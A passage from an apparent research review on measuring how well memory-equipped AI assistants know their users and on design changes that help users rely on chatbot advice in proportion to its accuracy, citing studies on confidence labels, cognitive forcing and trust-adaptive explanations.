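The volunteers also took the California Personality Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 480 questions, and tried to pick out their own results. Finally, the astrologers tried to match each chart to one of three sets of questionnaire results.

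| Task | Correct by chance | Correct choices | Controls choosing the same option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers pick their astrological description | 33% | 33.7% of 83 | 44.7% of 94 |
| Volunteers pick their questionnaire results | 33% | 44.6% of 56 | 42.0% of 50 |
| Astrologers match charts to questionnaire results | 33% | 34% of 116 | no controls |

In the second row, people chose their own results 44.6% of the time, but controls chose those same results, which weren't theirs, almost as often. Without the controls, the 44.6% would look like modest self-recognition.

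Carlson drew no conclusion about astrology from the volunteers' choices, because the same people couldn't recognise their own questionnaire results either. The results came as a graph of 18 scores, which may have been hard to relate to. A test of this kind therefore needs at least one description that is known to be accurate, to show that people can recognise themselves in that format. The astrologers' matching didn't depend on anyone's self-knowledge. They had predicted they would get at least 50% correct, but they got 34%, which was 3.3 standard errors lower.

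Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, objects that Carlson should have combined the astrologers' first and second choices, as he had planned to. Together, the two choices included the right profile 86 times, against about 77 expected by chance (p = 0.054). That is weak evidence for astrology, and the astrologers' prediction still fails. Ertel's criticisms of the design are more useful. He argues that profiles drawn at random may be too alike to tell apart, and that choosing between two is easier than choosing among three.

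In *Science versus the stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) asked 52 students to pick their own personality-test and astrological profiles over those of a randomly chosen classmate. About 80% recognised their personality-test profile, but they did no better than chance with the astrological one, according to Discover's *Are personality tests any more accurate than astrology?*. The students' accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both profiles, so the picking task revealed a difference that ratings alone could have hidden.

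Decoys can also be too easy to rule out. If the woman's description mentions a half-marathon and the others mention grandchildren and exams, she can pick out her own by age alone. Decoys written for people of the same age, sex and occupation would test whether the assistant knows more about her than that.

Privacy complicates the choice of decoys. Carlson could use real participants' profiles because 18 scores on a graph don't identify anyone, but a chatbot's description might mention an illness or a divorce. Researchers would need permission to show it to strangers, or they could have the assistant write decoys about invented people. These decoys may be easy to spot, so controls should see them too.

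### Comparing the assistant with a cheaper guess

Researchers should also compare the assistant's accuracy with the accuracy of guesses made without the personal data, as Peng and colleagues did when they built some twins from demographics alone.

That comparison is easy when everyone answers the same questions. For claims tailored to one user, researchers could put each claim to a group of similar people and count how many say it is true of them. Adding up these base rates gives the number of hits to expect from luck:

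extra hits = claims that were right − sum of their base rates

If the assistant makes ten claims about the woman and eight are right, but the base rates add up to 6.5, it got 1.5 more right than expected. Chance alone would typically move the total by about that much, so ten claims can't show that the assistant knows her. The same average surplus over hundreds of users would be convincing.

### Showing predictions to only some users

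Sealed predictions show how well the assistant can foresee behaviour it doesn't influence. To find out how much it does influence, researchers can show a random half of users their predictions and keep the rest sealed:

effect of showing = accuracy of shown predictions − accuracy of sealed predictions

Suppose the assistant predicts that each of 200 people will skip a run, and tells only 100 of them. If 75 of the people it told skip the run, compared with 60 of the others, telling them raised the prediction's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Telling people could also lower accuracy, if they set out to prove the assistant wrong.

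Adomavicius and colleagues learned more by deliberately altering predicted ratings than by comparing people who saw unaltered predictions with people who saw none. The unaltered predictions were too low about as often as they were too high, so they left the average rating unchanged. Altering a joke's predicted rating is harmless, but it would be hard to justify doing the same to a prediction about someone's health.

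### Testing carry-over to unrelated advice

The woman's confidence in the assistant's answers about ibuprofen matters more than her confidence in its guesses about running. Biswas and colleagues measured how confidence carries over between tasks by asking people, before each new task, how accurate they expected the AI to be. The same question would work here. Researchers could confirm or refute some of the assistant's predictions about the user, then ask how accurate the user expects its medical answers to be before showing any.

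Researchers should randomly assign users to see either the chatbot's correct predictions or its wrong ones. Otherwise, people with predictable lives would see more correct ones, and they may also differ in other ways. If researchers already have 30 sealed predictions for each person, of which perhaps 21 were right, they could show three correct ones to some people and three wrong ones to others without making up any results. A third group should see none, because *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that people adjust their reliance to an assistant's record only when they get feedback.

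This selection misleads participants even though every revealed prediction is real. They would have to agree in advance to being given incomplete information, and researchers should show them the full score afterwards. Revealing three predictions at random would avoid the problem, but only about one person in 50 would then see three misses, so the study would need far more people.

### How many predictions are enough

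The number of checked predictions needed to estimate accuracy depends on the accuracy itself, *p*, and the margin of error, *m*:

number needed = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Measuring accuracy of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 81 predictions (3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.01). Measuring it to within five points takes 323. To check calibration, a researcher would need to test the woman's 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% judgements separately. Testing each to within about 10 points takes roughly 81 predictions per level if accuracy is near 70%, or more than 300 in total. Few people would answer that many questions about themselves for this.

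Picking tasks need more participants, since each person usually makes only one choice. Carlson planned for 128 volunteers, enough to put the astrologers' predicted 50% success rate four standard errors above chance. The 83 who finished reduced that margin to 3.2 standard errors.

Pooling answers across users solves much of the problem. If 900 people each answer 30 questions and the correlation between outcomes for the same person is 0.1, their 27,000 answers carry as much information as about 6,900 independent ones. That gives a margin of error of about one percentage point for average accuracy.

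Averaging calibration across users can hide large errors. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time about half its users and 50% of the time about the rest, and every user is 70% confident in its answers. The pooled figures show perfect calibration, although each user's confidence is off by 20 points.

A multilevel model estimates the assistant's accuracy for each person by combining that person's record with the group's. Suppose true accuracy averages 70% across users, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the assistant got 24 of the woman's 30 questions right, or 80%. Her own record gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.21 ÷ 30), or 0.59, so the estimate for her is 70 + 0.59 × 10, about 76%. The estimate is lower than her raw score because the raw score probably includes some luck.

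### A proposed protocol

No published study appears to combine all these parts. The proposed design below would recruit 900 adults who have used an assistant with memory for at least six months.

1. **Choose the questions.** Researchers write a common pool of yes-or-no questions about the coming week and current preferences. A separate model removes any that a participant's stored notes already answer, so no researcher has to read the notes.
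2. **Seal the predictions.** The assistant predicts each person's answers to 30 questions. A copy of the same model predicts them from demographics alone.
3. **Collect answers and confidence.** Participants answer each question and estimate how likely the hidden prediction is to match. Repeating a few questions two weeks later would show how consistent their own answers are.
4. **Test carry-over.** The software randomly shows each person three correct predictions, three wrong ones or none. Everyone then estimates how accurate the assistant will be on drug interactions, and judges the same ten answers, which a pharmacist has checked.
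5. **Test the effect of showing predictions.** Participants answer 20 more questions, with the prediction visible for a random ten.
6. **Test recognition.** Participants pick the assistant's description of them from three, with decoys matched on age, sex and occupation. A matched control chooses from the same three. Participants also try to pick out a summary of their own earlier answers, to check that they can recognise themselves.
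7. **Explain.** Researchers reveal the full results and how they selected the three predictions.

The order matters because seeing predictions or descriptions earlier would contaminate the carry-over test. That test also determines the group size. If people who see three hits rate the assistant's knowledge of them 20 points higher than people who see three misses, the rates that Biswas and colleagues found imply a difference of 6 to 8 points for medicine. Assuming that estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the study needs about 270 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference.

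The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Comparison | Result | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in sealed predictions and their accuracy | 82% and 70% | Overtrust of 12 points |
| Accuracy with personal data and with demographics alone | 70% and 66% | Personal data adds 4 points |
| Accuracy of shown and sealed predictions in step 5 | 76% and 70% | Showing predictions adds 6 points |
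| Own description chosen by participants and by controls | 48% and 40% | Personal fit adds 8 points |
| Expected medical accuracy after three hits, three misses or none | 80%, 73% and 78% | Hits and misses differ by 7 points |
| Actual accuracy on a large set of similar medical questions | 75% | Overtrust of 5 points after three hits |

The last row needs a larger set of questions because ten answers are far too few to measure the assistant's medical accuracy. In this example, people who saw no predictions were already 3 points too confident about medicine, so the correct predictions would account for only 2 of the 5 points.

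People who agree to all this may trust their assistant more than those who refuse, so the study should report how many declined and at which step. Privacy also limits what other teams can check. Peng and colleagues published their participants' answers but could not share the identifiers needed to contact them again, so other teams can test new models on the existing questions but cannot ask the same people further questions.

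## What helps users trust a chatbot the right amount

A useful change to a chatbot widens the gap between how often users follow its right advice and how often they follow its wrong advice. A warning that makes people follow less advice, whether right or wrong, reduces over-reliance without improving their judgement. Several changes have lowered reliance in experiments, but fewer have widened the gap, and almost none of the experiments involved a chatbot that knew anything about its user.

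### Reminders, highlighting and unstated answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three changes with 400 US adults. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was wrong on the logic questions about half the time, and answered again.

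One group saw plain advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. The researchers highlighted the words GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence for a third group, and gave a fourth the reasons for an answer but not the answer itself. The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
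| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three groups followed wrong advice less often than the group with plain advice, but two of them also seemed to follow right advice less often. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice (p = 0.04). That was one of 36 comparisons in the main results, and the reminder had no such effect on the jar estimates. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, so its effect may wear off with repetition. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ detectably between the groups.

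The jar experiment shows that a change can lower reliance without improving judgement. The implied answer left out the last step of the calculation, so people had to finish the sum themselves. They moved towards unhelpful advice less often than the plain-advice group (57% against 85%), but they also moved towards helpful advice less often (67% against 91%). They spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on the question.

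Highlighting improbable words made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The highlights may have confused them, because a model can give a word a low probability when a synonym would also fit, even if it gives the claim itself a high probability.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score seems more direct, because it shows users which answers to doubt. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half the puzzles, and could then change their answer. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

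On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence when the advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five the label was always "moderately confident". Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were correct and by 2 points when they were reversed.

A real chatbot's scores would probably help less than the fitting labels did, because those labels were well calibrated and separated every right answer from every wrong one. The fitting and poorly fitting labels were also on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles themselves may explain some of the difference in results.

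Misleading confidence labels caused both overtrust and undertrust. They made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one labeled as high confidence. When right advice was labeled as low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they corrected it.

Participants also rated advice as more useful when it sounded sure. On a four-point scale, high-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The accuracy of the confidence labels made less difference, with averages of 2.21 for advice with accurate labels and 2.09 for advice with misleading ones. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore have more reason to make its chatbot sound confident than to make that confidence accurate.

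### Scores that users cannot check

A confidence score comes from the same system as the answer, so a user who can't check the answer usually can't check the score either. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

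Only 26% of the people using the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence scores were too high, and most thought the scores were about right. They accepted more of its advice than people using the well-calibrated AI did (70% versus 57%), but the advice improved their accuracy less (by 7 points versus 12). The underconfident AI also helped less than the well-calibrated one, because people rejected too much good advice.

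It is hard for users to notice when a chatbot's confidence scores are 10 points too high. If the scores average 80% but only 70% of the answers are right, a user would need to check about 140 answers to show the difference reliably. Someone who asks for personal advice will rarely find out how that many answers turned out.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice question and a summary of the AI's performance. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. But they also trusted its answers less, even though it was still right 70% of the time. They accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

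With practice, people can learn to interpret an overconfident AI's confidence scores, as participants did in Li and Steyvers's dot-counting task over 50 rounds of immediate feedback. Without such feedback, a more accurate score will probably help users more than a warning that the existing score is inaccurate.

### How far a model can flag its own errors

Even an honest confidence score is limited by the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a simulated model had to withhold about half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Over 1,000 questions, it would lose 390 right answers to prevent fewer than 250 wrong ones.

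The loss depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If its AUC were 0.85, the top of the usual range in published studies of factual questions, instead of 0.71, it would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUC reaches about 0.95. Some of the published figures come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so current models may do better. The argument also concerns models answering questions about obscure facts without a search tool. A model that can search could look up the answer, but it still has to recognise when it needs to.

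The paper recommends that models express doubt instead of withholding answers. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 of them are right. Withholding them all deprives the user of 60 right answers, while stating them all as fact gives the user 40 wrong answers with no warning. Hedging each one appropriately keeps the right answers and warns the user that any answer could be wrong. A model could do this without knowing which answers are true, because its wording only has to match its own uncertainty, defined as how likely it would be to give a conflicting answer if asked again.

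But a model that makes the same mistake every time will still sound sure. Memory could make such mistakes more common, because a stored note of a user's mistaken belief may push the model towards the same wrong answer each time it tries the question.

The paper also argues that the trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping useful answers "dissolves" when models hedge honestly. That seems too optimistic, because users have to respond well to the hedge. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study often rejected correct advice when it came with low confidence. So if a model hedged on answers it would otherwise withhold, users would still discard some of the correct ones.

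### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

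In the forcing versions, people had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The ordinary versions showed the advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary advice | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | no advice to follow | 64% | 48% |
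| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those with no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing as with ordinary advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people answered about 67% of questions correctly with forcing and 72% with ordinary advice, so forcing led them to follow less of the good advice as well as less of the bad.

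This trade-off gets worse as the AI improves. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Forcing might still be worthwhile for questions about drug interactions, where following one wrong answer could do more harm than ignoring several right ones.

The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting. Requiring users to commit first would also be awkward in a chat, because someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablets often has no answer of her own.

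People found the forcing versions more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but no more difficult. They liked and trusted them slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from forcing on the full task, which included choosing the best substitute. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their success rate from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a statistically clear increase.

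The kind of thinking users are asked to do also affects how much they rely on an AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort, but users thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Combining the two exercises brought no clear benefit.

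Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. By that reasoning, a link to the relevant line of the ibuprofen leaflet should help the woman more than three paragraphs explaining the pharmacology.

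### Adjusting to the user's trust

The changes so far treat every user alike. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) instead changed the advice according to how much each person trusted the AI, in *Adjust for Trust*. Participants solved 30 problems, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions.

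Trust affected how the doctors used the AI's advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

If a person's last trust rating was below 5, the system added a short explanation supporting its next answer. If the rating was above 8, the system added a reason the answer might be wrong. With a simulated AI, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and improved final accuracy by 10–19% when trust was low. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved final accuracy by 8–20%. Giving everyone the same explanations all the time worked less well.

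A test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had similar results. The table covers science questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

| | Same advice for everyone | Advice adjusted to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers rejected when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

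This is some of the best evidence that a change can improve the match between reliance and accuracy, because both kinds of mistake became less common. The groups were small, though, with 30 people each for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

Making people wait 10 seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance when their trust was high, but a pause with a message that the AI was thinking did not reduce under-reliance when their trust was low.

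The method would be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot, because users don't rate their trust after every answer or learn whether the answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from each person's interactions, but the best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings, and no method reliably identified very high or low trust. An assistant with memory might do better, since it could track how often a user challenges its answers.

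High trust isn't always overtrust. A trust rating of 9 may be reasonable for an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and arguing against its answers could then do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare trust with accuracy. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a display that attempts this by showing a score for the system's trustworthiness, an estimate of the user's trust, and a warning when the two differ. Its developers tested it with only 15 people, too few to show whether it improves reliance.

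A company could misuse the method by adopting only the half that wins over doubtful users. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using estimates of trust to manipulate people, and recommend telling users that the system is estimating their trust.

### Showing what memory contributed

None of these changes shows users how memory affected an answer. Some products already let users check this, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether these features bring people's reliance on a chatbot closer to what its accuracy warrants.

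One option is to show users which memories shaped an answer. ChatGPT has a list of sources that lets users open the chat, note or file behind a personalised answer, correct or delete a saved memory, or mark a source as irrelevant. VentureBeat reports that the list arrived with GPT-5.5 Instant and works with all of ChatGPT's models. If the woman saw that reassurance about ibuprofen drew on a note of her own belief about painkillers, she would know not to treat it as independent confirmation.

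The list could also increase overtrust. OpenAI acknowledges that it is incomplete, and a row of true facts about the user might make an answer seem better supported than it is. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations inflated people's confidence in answers. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) reports that older adults preferred a conversational assistant's explanations of emergency alerts when they were based on the surroundings rather than the user's history. For routine reminders, they rated the two kinds about equally. The ratings measured opinions, not whether people relied on the right advice.

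A list of stored memories can also mislead users because the assistant may not use them. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports that on LongMemEval, a standard test of chatbot memory, 54% of the memories needed for an answer were never retrieved. The woman might see her blood pressure tablets in the settings and assume that the assistant had considered them. To prevent that mistake, a display would have to show which relevant memories the assistant used and which it did not.

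Users can also compare the chatbot's usual answer with one given without memory. OpenAI lets them start a temporary chat that ignores their memories and custom instructions, although they must choose this before the conversation begins. The comparison could expose errors caused by irrelevant notes, which the models in Feng and colleagues' tests were bad at ignoring. The woman would have to mention her tablets again in the temporary chat, because an answer that didn't account for them could be more dangerous than the usual one. She should also ask each version more than once, because a chatbot can give different answers from the same information.

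No major chatbot seems to show the two answers side by side. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted more selective control, such as switching on only the memories relevant to a task, and wanted to see how memory influenced answers. The study did not test whether these features would improve users' judgement.

A record of past correct and incorrect answers is also only a proposal for personal assistants. Feedback on individual answers makes people rely less on an assistant that is often wrong, but Li and colleagues' second experiment suggests that a performance summary could also make them reject good advice. The record would need to include the errors that users forget and report each topic separately. For the woman, it might show 24 correct predictions out of 30 about her routine and no checked answers about medicines. For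 advice whose outcome she will never learn, the record would have to use the assistant's results on similar questions with known answers.
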